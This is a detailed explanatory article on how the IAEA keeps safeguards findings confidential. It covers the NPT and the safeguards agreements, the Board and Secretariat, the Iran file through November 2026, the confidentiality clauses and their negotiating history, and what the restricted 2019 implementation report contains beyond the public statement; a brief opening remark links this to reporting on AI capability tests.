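# Confidential IAEA safeguards reports, their public summaries and the Iran leaks, with lessons for reporting on AI capabilities

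## What does the IAEA check, and who receives its reports?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear technology. Its inspectors also check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations, research reactors and fuel plants into weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Member governments get long reports on the findings, which they are supposed to keep confidential, and the public gets a short statement once a year. The reports on Iran are the well-known exception, because news agencies usually obtain them on the day they go out. Governments and AI companies now face a similar decision about who should read the full results of tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems, and how much to tell everyone else.

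### The treaty bargain

Most safeguards are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which states began signing in July 1968. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

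The treaty's articles, reproduced in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), amount to a trade. States without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them (Article II) and accept inspections to verify the promise (Article III). In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a claim to share in equipment and know-how (Article IV). The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass their weapons on or help anyone else get them (Article I), and all parties agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI).

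The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only the states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty have made voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA, which cover some of their facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and their agreements cover only particular plants and materials.

### What inspectors may look at

Article III obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. These agreements are modelled on a 1972 IAEA document, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*. Under this model, a state accepts checks "on all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", which in practice means uranium, plutonium and thorium, wherever the state has them.

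The IAEA's method resembles an audit. The state tells the agency how much nuclear material it holds, where it is, and what has changed. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, then measure and sample the material to check that the records are right. They also visit during construction and after maintenance to confirm that a building matches the design the state gave them. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and tamper-evident seals. If the seals are intact and the footage has no gaps, inspectors can trust the last measurement. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", and if inspectors lose it, they have to find and measure the material again.

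How often inspectors must return depends on the material. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, Liechtenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Iran's Bushehr power reactor runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

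A weakness of comprehensive agreements is that nearly all the checking starts from what the state has declared. In its overview of safeguards, the IAEA notes that routine inspections may go only to "strategic points", the places in a facility through which nuclear material should flow. The agency can ask for a special inspection if it finds the state's explanations inadequate, but an undeclared plant gives it little reason to do so. Iraq ran an undeclared weapons programme until 1991 without the agency detecting it.

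In response, the Board of Governors, the agency's main decision-making body, approved the model additional protocol in 1997. A state that signs an additional protocol must report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may visit any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they request the visit in connection with an inspection or design check there. They may also take environmental samples outside declared locations, where traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal unreported work. Signing is optional, but a state with a comprehensive agreement that signs must accept the whole protocol.

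As of 30 June 2025, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of these, 138 had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. Another 47 had no additional protocol in force, including Iran, which signed one in 2003 but never ratified it.

What the agency can conclude about a state depends on which agreements the state has signed. If the state has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency can conclude at most that the nuclear material the state declared stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has the additional protocol, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country stayed in peaceful use, usually after years of evaluation. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), given to the Board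 in June 2026, has the latest count. The agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about states with the original small quantities protocol, an old form of exemption for states that hold little or no nuclear material. That exemption suspends both the state's first inventory report and the agency's right to verify. There were 13 such states in mid-2025.

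This is a large, routine operation, and most of it never makes the news. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### Who finds and who decides

The Secretariat is the agency's staff of about 2,500 people. Its Department of Safeguards carries out inspections and evaluations and drafts the reports. The Director General heads the Secretariat and signs what it sends out. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since December 2019.

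The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, sits above the Secretariat. It meets about five times a year, approves safeguards agreements and supervises the inspections. According to NTI's *IAEA Board of Governors* (2024), the Board itself designates 13 members, and the General Conference, the annual assembly of all member states, elects the other 22. Under the agency's founding Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the designated seats go to the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", with some adjustment so that every region has one. The elected seats follow regional quotas.

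Under the Statute, the Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval. The Director General works under the Board's control, so the Board can tell the Secretariat to investigate a country and report back. Neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from any outside source, including individual governments, and member states promise not to pressure them.

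Inspectors and analysts establish the facts. The Board, which consists of governments with their own interests, decides whether those facts amount to a breach and what to do about it. It decides by a simple majority of those voting, except on the budget, which needs two-thirds, and no member has a veto. The agency must notify the UN Security Council of any matter that concerns international peace and security.

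ABC 17 News reported in December 2025 that the IAEA has 181 member states. Those outside the Board have no vote on it, but they receive its papers.

### Three layers of information

The IAEA produces a full report for governments and a short version for the public, but the largest body of information it holds goes to neither.

IAEA reporting starts with the inspection files, which contain measurements, camera footage, sample results, states' declarations and the Secretariat's internal evaluations. For each country, a "State evaluation group" of safeguards staff reviews all the relevant information the agency holds, including satellite images and open sources. The group also works out how the country might in theory get material for a bomb, how long each route would take, and which inspections would detect it. Its plan then goes through several levels of management. Other member states do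 not see these files. A government knows what it has declared and what inspectors did on its soil, but for other countries it relies on what the Secretariat chooses to put in a report. In *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, McIntosh and Burr found in 2015 that historians could not consult any of the Safeguards Department's records, even though they go back to the 1960s.

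The middle layer consists of restricted reports, which the Secretariat marks "For official use only". They are addressed to the Board, which has 35 member governments, but officials from all 181 IAEA member states can read them. The agency puts Board documents on a website called GovAtom. Jensby, Chong Mejia de Requat and Glass, in *GovAtom*, list who may register: Board members, staff in the permanent missions of all member states, and officials in those states' competent authorities, such as a nuclear regulator. If each state registered only two people, more than 360 people could open a restricted report, and a large mission will have more than two. Iran is a member too, so it can read the reports on itself and on other states.

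At one time, some Board documents were marked for participants only and did not go to all member states, according to a 1996 Secretariat paper cited by McIntosh and Burr. With 191 states under safeguards and 181 members, at least ten countries that have agreed to inspections still don't get the Board's papers.

The main public document is the annual Safeguards Statement, which comes with a background section. The Director General's opening speech at each Board meeting is also public, although journalists may not attend the meeting. In its press notice for the March session, the IAEA (2026) said it would provide the text of the speech straight after delivery. The agenda in the notice also shows which countries were given their own items, including North Korea, Syria, Iran and Ukraine.

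The Board can "derestrict" a report, which means agreeing to publish it. It has done this with many of the Iran reports after discussing them, but not with the full annual report.

| Document | What it covers | Who gets it first | What the public gets officially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR), once a year | Conclusions for all states, and how well states and inspectors did their part | Member states, in time for the Board's June meeting | The Safeguards Statement and background section, after the Board agrees |
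| Report on a single state, quarterly for Iran | Material, access and unresolved questions in that state | Member states, shortly before a Board meeting | The full text, if the Board derestricts it |
| Occasional notice between Board meetings | One development that the Director General does not want to hold for the next regular report | Member states | The full text, if the Board derestricts it |
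| Information circular (INFCIRC) | Agreements, and letters that states ask the agency to circulate | Everyone | The full text |

The annual report is the broadest of these and usually the least noticed. Hibbs (2013), in *Safeguards in the Spotlight*, describes governors picking it up in a stack of papers outside the boardroom each June, taking note of it in the meeting and filing it away. Reports on single states get far more attention. Since a Board resolution of November 2025, the Director General has sent those on Iran to the Security Council at the same time as the Board.

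States can use information circulars to respond to the agency's reports. On 31 May 2025 the Director General sent member states a restricted report on Iran. Three days later Iran's mission in Vienna submitted a rebuttal and asked the agency to circulate it. The agency did so in an unrestricted document, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

### The Iran file, 2002 to November 2026

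In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, and the agency began to investigate. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council then adopted six resolutions against it (Congressional Research Service, *Iran’s Nuclear Program*). In July 2015 Iran accepted tighter limits and closer inspection in a deal with six powers. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be operating. By the agency's estimate, Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation under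 a July 2025 law, and the old Security Council resolutions came back into force that September. Newsday reported that by late February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction. Iran let them into none of the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Their attacks killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit nuclear facilities again. An interim accord followed in June. Grossi said it gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). By 13 November 2026 the agency still did not know what had become of the enriched uranium, or the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the first strikes. Six days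 later Grossi told the Board that inspectors had spent the last quarter at a single site, the Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

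## Why does the agency keep inspection findings confidential, and what do the rules say?

States let IAEA inspectors into plants that are closed to almost everyone else, partly because the agency has promised to keep what it learns confidential. The promise appears in the agency's Statute, in each state's safeguards agreement and in the additional protocol. These texts bind the agency and its staff, but none clearly binds the member governments that receive its reports.

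### What the clauses forbid

Article VII.F of the Statute bars the Director General and the staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. The duty is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector can still report to a superior and the Director General can still report to the Board. The Statute does not define confidential information, and the clause does not cover diplomats, who work for their own governments. Iran's atomic energy spokesman invoked the clause in October 2021 while complaining about the detail in agency reports, according to the state news agency IRNA (2021).

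Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model for comprehensive safeguards agreements applies to the agency as a whole. It contains four rules:

1. The agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information that it learns while applying the agreement.
2. It may not publish any information it obtained in connection with the agreement, or pass it to any state, organisation or person.
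3. As an exception, it may give specific information about safeguards in the state to the Board, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, but only "to the extent necessary" for the agency to meet its responsibilities under the agreement.
4. The Board may decide to publish "summarized information" on nuclear material under safeguards, if the states directly concerned agree.

The second rule is far wider than the first. It covers anything the agency obtained through safeguards, secret or not, even the date of an inspection. A report to the Board is lawful only because of the exception in the third rule. That exception mentions the Board and the staff but not the other member states, although in practice officials from all 181 member states can read Board papers.

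Read literally, the fourth rule lets the agency publish only summaries about nuclear material, and only if the inspected state consents. It isn't obvious how this fits with the Board's practice of derestricting whole reports on Iran, which also cover access and unanswered questions.

Iran accepted the same four rules as Article 5 of its own agreement, which took effect on 15 May 1974. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) follows the model almost word for word. Most countries' agreements also follow the model. In *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook from the US government's Brookhaven laboratory, Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019) list as exceptions only the agreements with Japan, with Argentina and Brazil, and with the states of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Japan's agreement still includes the secrecy duty, as Article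 6.

Paragraph 8 of the model agreement also limits the information the agency may require to the minimum it needs. If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, it can ask inspectors to study the documents on its own premises, so the agency never takes a copy. This probably protects the information better than any promise of confidentiality, because the agency has no copy that could leak.

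Article 15 of the 1997 model additional protocol also covers confidentiality. It requires the agency to maintain "a stringent regime" against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include general principles for handling the information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. Article 15 doesn't list who may read the information, but paragraph 5 does.

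The confidentiality regime covers information from ordinary safeguards agreements as well as from the Additional Protocol, so it applies to Iran, which never ratified its protocol. During negotiations on the model protocol, Britain wanted to cut a phrase that made this coverage clear, and Iran was among the countries that argued for keeping it (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*).

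### Inside the Secretariat

When the protocol talks began in July 1996, the Secretariat already had internal rules on safeguards information and staff rules that dealt with classified material, and new staff took an oath of service. Paragraph 5 adds a need-to-know test, under which employees may see information about a state only if their safeguards duties require it.

The Secretariat told the negotiators that it needed practical measures to protect information physically and to stop staff from leaking it during their service or after retirement. It also wanted firmer legal backing, and was considering penalty clauses for the staff regulations similar to those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors.

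The Secretariat argued that the protocol should contain a clear duty but leave out the methods, because practical measures need constant improvement. The negotiators agreed. In February 1997 the Secretariat sent the Board a paper describing its regime. The Board broadly endorsed it in March but asked for a supplement that took up members' suggestions, and a further paper followed in November. Rosenthal and colleagues list three more, from 1998, 1999 and 2002. The 1998 paper included notices to staff about their obligations. Keeping the details outside the protocol makes them easy to update, but outsiders who want to know how the agency classifies and stores confidential information have to find Board papers instead of reading a treaty.

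The agency can discipline or dismiss employees, but it has much less power over former staff. During the 1996 talks, Brazil cited the difficulty of prosecuting former inspectors as a reason to give the agency less information. The concern had a precedent. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as inspectors joined the public debate over whether safeguards would have caught any misuse of the reactor in time, as *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recalls.

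### How much detail does the Board need?

Under paragraph 5, the detail in a Board report must serve the agency's responsibilities under the agreement. Other paragraphs of the IAEA model agreement show what these can involve. The Board may decide that a state must urgently take some step so that inspectors can verify its nuclear material (paragraph 18). It may also find that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, and can then report the matter to the Security Council (paragraph 19).

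When nothing is wrong, the Board needs only a sentence or two about a country. If it is considering a finding under paragraph 19, it needs amounts, places, dates and the state's explanations, because governments with opposed interests are unlikely to act on the Secretariat's word alone. The rules therefore allow more detail as suspicion grows, so a state loses much of its privacy during a dispute with the agency, when it most wants to keep it.

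A state could argue for a narrower reading, in which the Board gets the conclusion and the Secretariat keeps the figures. The model agreement has no test for choosing between these readings, and no independent party reviews a report before it goes out. The Director General decides what to include, and the Board can ask for more. A state that objects can ask the Board to consider the question, join that discussion, and take most kinds of dispute to arbitration, but by then every member state has the report.

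### Who answers for a leak?

Several governments saw this gap in 1996 and proposed ways to fill it:

| Country | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Set out handling principles, staff conditions, protective measures and breach procedures; have the Board approve the regime and receive a report on it every year | Mostly accepted, with periodic review instead of the yearly report |
| Germany | Have each member state treat a breach by an agency employee as a breach of its own secrecy laws | Not in the final text |
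| Brazil | Have the agency and the affected state use all available means against whoever disclosed the information | Not in the final text |
| Spain | Spell out the agency's own responsibility if confidentiality fails | Not in the final text |
| South Korea | Create a small independent commission of states to enforce the rules and monitor inspectors | Not in the final text |

Nearly all of these proposals deal with leaks by agency employees. Only Brazil's wording was broad enough to cover a diplomat who gives a Board paper to a reporter, and it was dropped. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that Article 15 requires procedures for breaches but leaves the Secretariat and the Board to decide what to do and who should do it. This is awkward when Board papers leak, because the governments on the Board are among the suspects.

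An inspected state could try to hold the agency itself responsible for a leak. In 1996 the Secretariat pointed to paragraph 17 of the model agreement, under which a state and the agency settle claims for damage from safeguards according to international law. But the state would probably have to show that the agency had failed to take "every precaution", or that sending a report to member governments amounted to publishing it. Either would be hard to show if someone in a national mission had leaked the report.

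In January 2010 Rosenthal and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case in which the agency had violated its duty of confidentiality. They were presumably thinking of commercial secrets and the agency's own conduct, not of Board papers that appear in the press.

### Commercial secrets

The oldest reason for the confidentiality rules is the fear of industrial espionage. When states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, some states without nuclear weapons were building large civilian nuclear industries. They worried that inspectors would learn trade secrets, and they wanted the nuclear powers to open their civilian plants to inspectors on the same terms, according to a history on the IAEA's website.

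In 1969, a year before it signed the treaty, Japan pressed hard for equal treatment with the United States, which strongly resisted. The Japan Times (2012) reported from declassified papers that Japan then asked for the same treatment as Euratom, which ran its own inspections in Western Europe for the IAEA to draw on. Rosenthal and colleagues explain in their textbook that the United States meant its voluntary offer agreement to place the same burden on both sides' industries.

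The Board set up a committee in April 1970 to write the model agreement, and it finished the following March after 82 sessions. The industrial states had leverage because a number of them had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until they had a satisfactory safeguards text. Ungerer, West Germany's representative, described the result in *Safeguards*, which opens a set of short essays by five of the negotiators. The agency would get only the minimum information, it would have to keep commercial secrets, and a state could refuse a particular inspector. Ungerer thought a number of countries might never have ratified the treaty without an agreement.

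Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, explained that Japanese industry wanted the agency to divide the fuel cycle into blocks and measure what goes in and out of each one, leaving alone the normal work and proprietary information inside. Inspectors could then check that no uranium had gone missing without seeing how a process worked. This is one reason the model agreement directs routine inspections to "strategic points". Even so, Japan's foreign ministry was still weighing the arguments for ratification in January 1975, and it insisted that the country's safeguards agreement match Euratom's.

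The same fears returned in 1996, when the agency proposed to collect much more information under the additional protocol. The Secretariat's first two drafts had no confidentiality article, and the third had a single sentence promising a stringent regime. Japan objected that the draft included no mechanism for putting that sentence into practice. Its delegate pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention had an annex on confidentiality, and asked the Secretariat to devise something workable and report back. Germany wanted the strictest possible regime. Spain said that the agency had never had a problem with confidentiality, but that the new protocol would cover more sensitive activities.

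Japan got much of what it asked for. The chemical weapons treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* has four parts: general principles, the conduct of staff, the protection of sensitive installations during inspections, and procedures for breaches. Article 15 of the protocol requires the first, second and fourth. A separate article on "managed access" covers the third by letting a state shield sensitive equipment while inspectors are on site.

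Even strong promises of secrecy did not persuade states to give the agency everything it wanted. The Secretariat asked for the annual production and capacity of firms that make sensitive equipment, such as the rotor tubes of enrichment centrifuges. Brazil replied that states should have the right to withhold this information. Belgium accepted reporting capacity but thought firms would be reluctant to reveal actual output. The United States argued that a large gap between the two figures might indicate undeclared work. Rosenthal and colleagues report that states finally agreed only to describe "the scale of operations" at each place. The agency gave up potentially useful data to protect commercial secrets, even though the same protocol required it to keep the data confidential.

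The promise has some practical effect. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, considers the agency's secrecy duty when a company asks the NRC not to send the agency commercially sensitive documents. But while commercial sensitivity is a good reason to withhold a centrifuge design or a fuel maker's output, it is a poor reason to withhold how much enriched uranium a government holds.

### National security

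None of the clauses mentions national security. One draft of the additional protocol's preamble referred to "classified and other confidential information", but the final version omits the word "classified". State secrets therefore have to come under the general phrase "other confidential information".

The model agreement allows for military secrets in one provision. A state may take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military purpose that the treaty allows, such as fuelling a submarine. It must tell the agency how much material it is taking out, but the arrangement must not require "classified knowledge of the military activity".

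Safeguards information could also help others do harm. A detailed plan of an enrichment plant could help another country build one, and a list of storage sites for highly enriched uranium could help a thief steal it or an air force bomb it. These risks exist even if the inspected state has nothing to hide. They are good reasons to keep layouts, design data and exact locations out of any report that more than 180 governments can read. The case for withholding stockpile totals is weaker, although a government might argue that reporting a growing stockpile could encourage an enemy to attack sooner.

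According to IAEA records, the Board's chairman spoke in 1996 of the need to balance the agency's access against each state's right to protect its "legitimate interests". Both sides can claim to want a balance, so this doesn't settle where the balance should lie.

### Intelligence from other states

The third reason became more important after the agency's failure in Iraq. Inspectors cannot search a whole country for undeclared plants, so they need leads, and some of the best come from other governments' spies and satellites. Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing this intelligence is risky for both the intelligence services and the inspecting body, but that arms control agreements cannot be verified effectively without it.

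The political scientists Allison Carnegie of Columbia University and Austin Carson of the University of Chicago argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) that secrecy makes this sharing possible. Their model starts with a government that has learned privately that another state is breaking a rule. If it publishes the evidence, it gets what they call "incrimination benefits", meaning that other governments may join in putting pressure on the violator, and the violator may back down. It also faces "adaptation costs", because the violator can work out where the evidence came from and respond, for example by changing its phones, moving its equipment or arresting the informant. A government that expects the costs to exceed the benefits will keep quiet.

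A government faces this "disclosure dilemma" only when both elements are present. It has little reason to release evidence that would incriminate nobody, and little reason to withhold evidence if the violator can't adapt. For instance, a country might learn that a satellite is watching its nuclear plant but not have the money to move the plant underground. Disclosure also does little harm if the source is about to become public anyway.

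An international organisation can change this calculation if it can keep a secret. The government gives its evidence only to the organisation, whose experts analyse it and act on it. The government therefore keeps much of the benefit, while the violator learns less about the source. Scholars usually value international organisations for spreading information, a role Carnegie and Carson compare to a conveyor belt. They argue that an organisation handling sensitive material should work more like a bank vault.

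They give historical examples of the drawbacks of withholding intelligence and of publicising it. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help them organise international pressure, but they withheld what they knew. In 1962 the Kennedy administration publicised its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won it a great deal of support. The CIA complained in a memorandum the next year that, because of the disclosure, "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future".

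If the model is right, better protection at the IAEA should lead governments to share more intelligence with it, and fewer states should then succeed in keeping nuclear plants secret. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested these predictions using new data on intelligence disclosures and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency became better able to protect intelligence, member states shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell, according to a summary by the political science site PoliSciData. The book adds interviews with officials and archival research.

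The archival cases convincingly support the first half of the argument, that governments withhold evidence to protect their sources. The statistical half deserves more caution, because only a few dozen states have ever seriously considered building a bomb. The agency also tightened its confidentiality rules in the 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended, the discoveries in Iraq had caused wide embarrassment, and inspectors were gaining environmental sampling and wider access. Any of these changes could have increased sharing or discouraged secret plants, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the tighter rules. Researchers also can't easily count intelligence transfers or secret plants, since the best-protected transfers and best-hidden plants never become known.

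Even if Carnegie and Carson's findings hold up, their argument applies mainly to the Secretariat's inspection files, where tips, intercepts and satellite images belong. Restricting a Board report would not hide a source from Iran, because Iran's diplomats get a copy. The need to protect sources is therefore a strong reason to write Board reports carefully, but it does little to justify keeping them from the public afterwards.

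In a separate article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson give another argument for discretion that does not depend on protecting sources. Publicising violations can make cheating look more common than people had thought, and can make each violation look more threatening to other states. Both effects may weaken the rules. If so, a public report might do damage even when it is accurate and harmless to intelligence services. But a government could use this argument to excuse the silence it already preferred. Carnegie and Carson expect enforcers who understand these dangers to publicise violations selectively.

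### Can the accused state answer?

Keeping the evidence secret protects the informant but makes it harder for the accused state to defend itself. A government that hasn't seen a document cannot show that it was forged or mistranslated, or that the equipment it mentions went to a hospital.

Russia has raised a version of this complaint for years. In late 2011 Director General Yukiya Amano relied partly on intelligence from member states when he suggested that Iran had done nuclear weapons work, and Moscow protested. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, reported that Russian diplomats had begun using the phrase "intelligence-driven". Amano conceded a year later that member states were asking "how far we should go" in widening the agency's approach.

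The safeguards agreements give an accused state only modest help. Before acting on a finding that it cannot rule out diversion, the Board must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. If the state raises a question about the agreement, it may take part in the Board's discussion of that question. But the state has no explicit right to see the evidence, and it cannot take this finding to arbitration. During the protocol negotiations, Argentina asked that the agency give each state the analysis behind its conclusions. The final text entitles states to the conclusions, and to the results of inquiries into questions the agency has raised with them, but not to the analysis.

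A government can also choose to pass on evidence about a rival and withhold evidence about a friend. The inspectors will then spend more of their time on the rival, even if they treat every tip fairly. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that this discretion gives well-informed states a subtle influence over international organisations, and they consider it a real drawback of their solution.

The best reply is that inspectors can use a tip to decide where to go, then rely on their own samples as evidence. They can put the results to the state, which can contest them without learning who supplied the tip. This works well for a plant that has handled uranium, because traces are hard to remove, but badly for old computer simulations or a building that the state has demolished or refuses to open. In those cases the Board may have little beyond the intelligence, and it has to decide how much to trust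 a source that neither it nor the accused state can examine.

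## What does the restricted annual report contain that the public statement leaves out?

The full Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) for 2019 is online, so anyone can compare it with the part the agency published. The Director General issued it to the Board on 29 April 2020. The blog Arms Control Law had a copy by 12 May (*2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, 2020). The public version came out in June.

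### Which parts reach the public

The IAEA's restricted *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) runs to more than 90 pages. On the opening page, the Director General invites the Board to take note of the whole report and to authorise the release of two parts, the Safeguards Statement and the background to it. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) contains the same request in the same words.

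| Part of the 2019 report | What it covers | Put forward for release? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening summary | The year's main developments | No |
| A. Safeguards Statement | The conclusions, by type of agreement | Yes |
| B. Background and summary | How the Secretariat reaches its conclusions, which states fall under each one, and short accounts of problems, improvements and spending | Yes |
| C. Safeguards implementation | Results for each group of states, with notes on particular countries | No |
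| D. Areas of difficulty | Late reports, refused access, poor measurements, visa problems | No |
| E. Strengthening safeguards | Planning, laboratories, cameras, seals, computer systems, training | No |
| F. Expenditures and resources | Budget, donors, staff, cost of safeguards in each state | No |
| G. Further activities | Voluntary reporting, and checks on two elements outside normal safeguards | No |
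| Appendix I | Totals for all states | No |
| Appendix II | Inspections, facilities and reports received, by group and by state | No |

Parts A and B take up the first 21 pages, and the Statement itself is less than two pages long. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (核物質管理センター), a foundation that follows safeguards, summarized the published text in *国際原子力機関（IAEA）による「2019年版保障措置声明」の公表について* (2020). The digest's paragraph numbers and counts of states match those in the restricted text throughout. The agency therefore seems to have published A and B almost unchanged, with one probable exception concerning Libya.

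Some of the information in the other parts is public elsewhere. The annex to the IAEA's ordinary annual report, for example, lists the number and types of facilities under safeguards in each state. Restricting the SIR hides how often inspectors visited a country's research reactor, but not the reactor's existence.

### From evidence to a conclusion

The published Part B explains how the Secretariat reaches its conclusions. It starts with the audit of a state's declared nuclear material. If nothing suggests that the state diverted any of it, the Secretariat can conclude that the declared material stayed in peaceful use.

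For plants that handle nuclear material in loose form, such as powder or gas, the audit partly comes down to arithmetic:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely exactly zero because every measurement has some error, so evaluators ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error would explain. In 2019 the Secretariat wrote 210 of these evaluations, covering 53 facilities.

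The harder task is to look for material and activities that the state has not declared. The Secretariat must evaluate everything it knows about the state's nuclear work, make short-notice visits under the additional protocol where necessary, and deal with every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency. If it completes this work and finds nothing that "in its judgement" would raise a proliferation concern, it can draw the broader conclusion.

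Part E describes the evidence behind these judgements. In 2019 inspectors collected 405 environmental swipe samples. The agency acquired 1,951 satellite images relating to 47 states, and its analysts wrote 147 reports on nuclear-related trade. Member states also reported 160 unfilled purchase enquiries for nuclear-related products to the agency.

The Secretariat repeats the exercise every year. It reached these results for 2019:

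| Position of the states at the end of 2019 | Number | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 69 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) |
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation unfinished | 62 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 44 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
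| Agreements on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The material, facilities and other items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer agreements (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty parties with no comprehensive agreement in force | 10 | None |

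The first five rows add up to the 183 states where the agency applied safeguards. North Korea is not in the table. It has had no inspectors since April 2009, and the agency could draw no conclusion about it.

Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can move to "integrated safeguards", under which it inspects declared plants less intensively because it is more confident that there are no undeclared ones. States can gain or lose the broader conclusion. Morocco received it for the first time for 2024, as Nuclear Engineering International reported in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The wording has changed since 2019. In the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the conclusion also depends on finding no indication of undeclared production or processing.

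States with very different records can receive the same conclusion. Barbados and Syria were both among the 44 states with only a comprehensive agreement, so the Secretariat reported for both that declared material had remained in peaceful activities. But the Secretariat also thought it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour had been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Iran was among the 62, alongside Costa Rica and Cyprus, because it was then applying the additional protocol provisionally under the 2015 nuclear deal. All of this is public in Part B, which lists the countries under each conclusion and has several paragraphs on Syria. For most other countries, Part B contains only the standard sentence.

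### Libya in the two texts

The number of states with the broader conclusion fell from 70 for 2018 to 69 for 2019. In the opening summary of the restricted report, the Secretariat mentions but does not name "one State" for which it had drawn the conclusion before but could not this time. On the online copy, a reader has typed "LIBYA" beside the line.

The opening summary is outside Parts A and B, so this announcement was not in the material proposed for release. But Part B gives both totals and lists the states, and comparing the lists for the two years shows that only Libya dropped out. Davenport (2020), in *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019*, pointed this out in the magazine Arms Control Today, and the Japanese digest's editors did so in a note.

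The reason is in footnote 41 in Part C of the restricted report. Libya had declared some nuclear material at one location under its additional protocol, but the agency still could not verify Libya's account of the material's actual status. This "eroded" the agency's ability to apply safeguards to the material and so affected its ability to draw the broader conclusion. The agency said it was working with Libya to resolve the problem.

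The agency probably did not publish this footnote. In the restricted Part B, the number 41 appears beside Libya's name, but the note is several pages later, in Part C. The Nuclear Material Control Center translated the agency's notes on Denmark, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Syria, and added its own notes on Libya's change of status, but gave no reason for the change. The editors would probably have included the reason if they had it, but they skipped some other footnotes, so the omission does not prove that the agency left this one unpublished.

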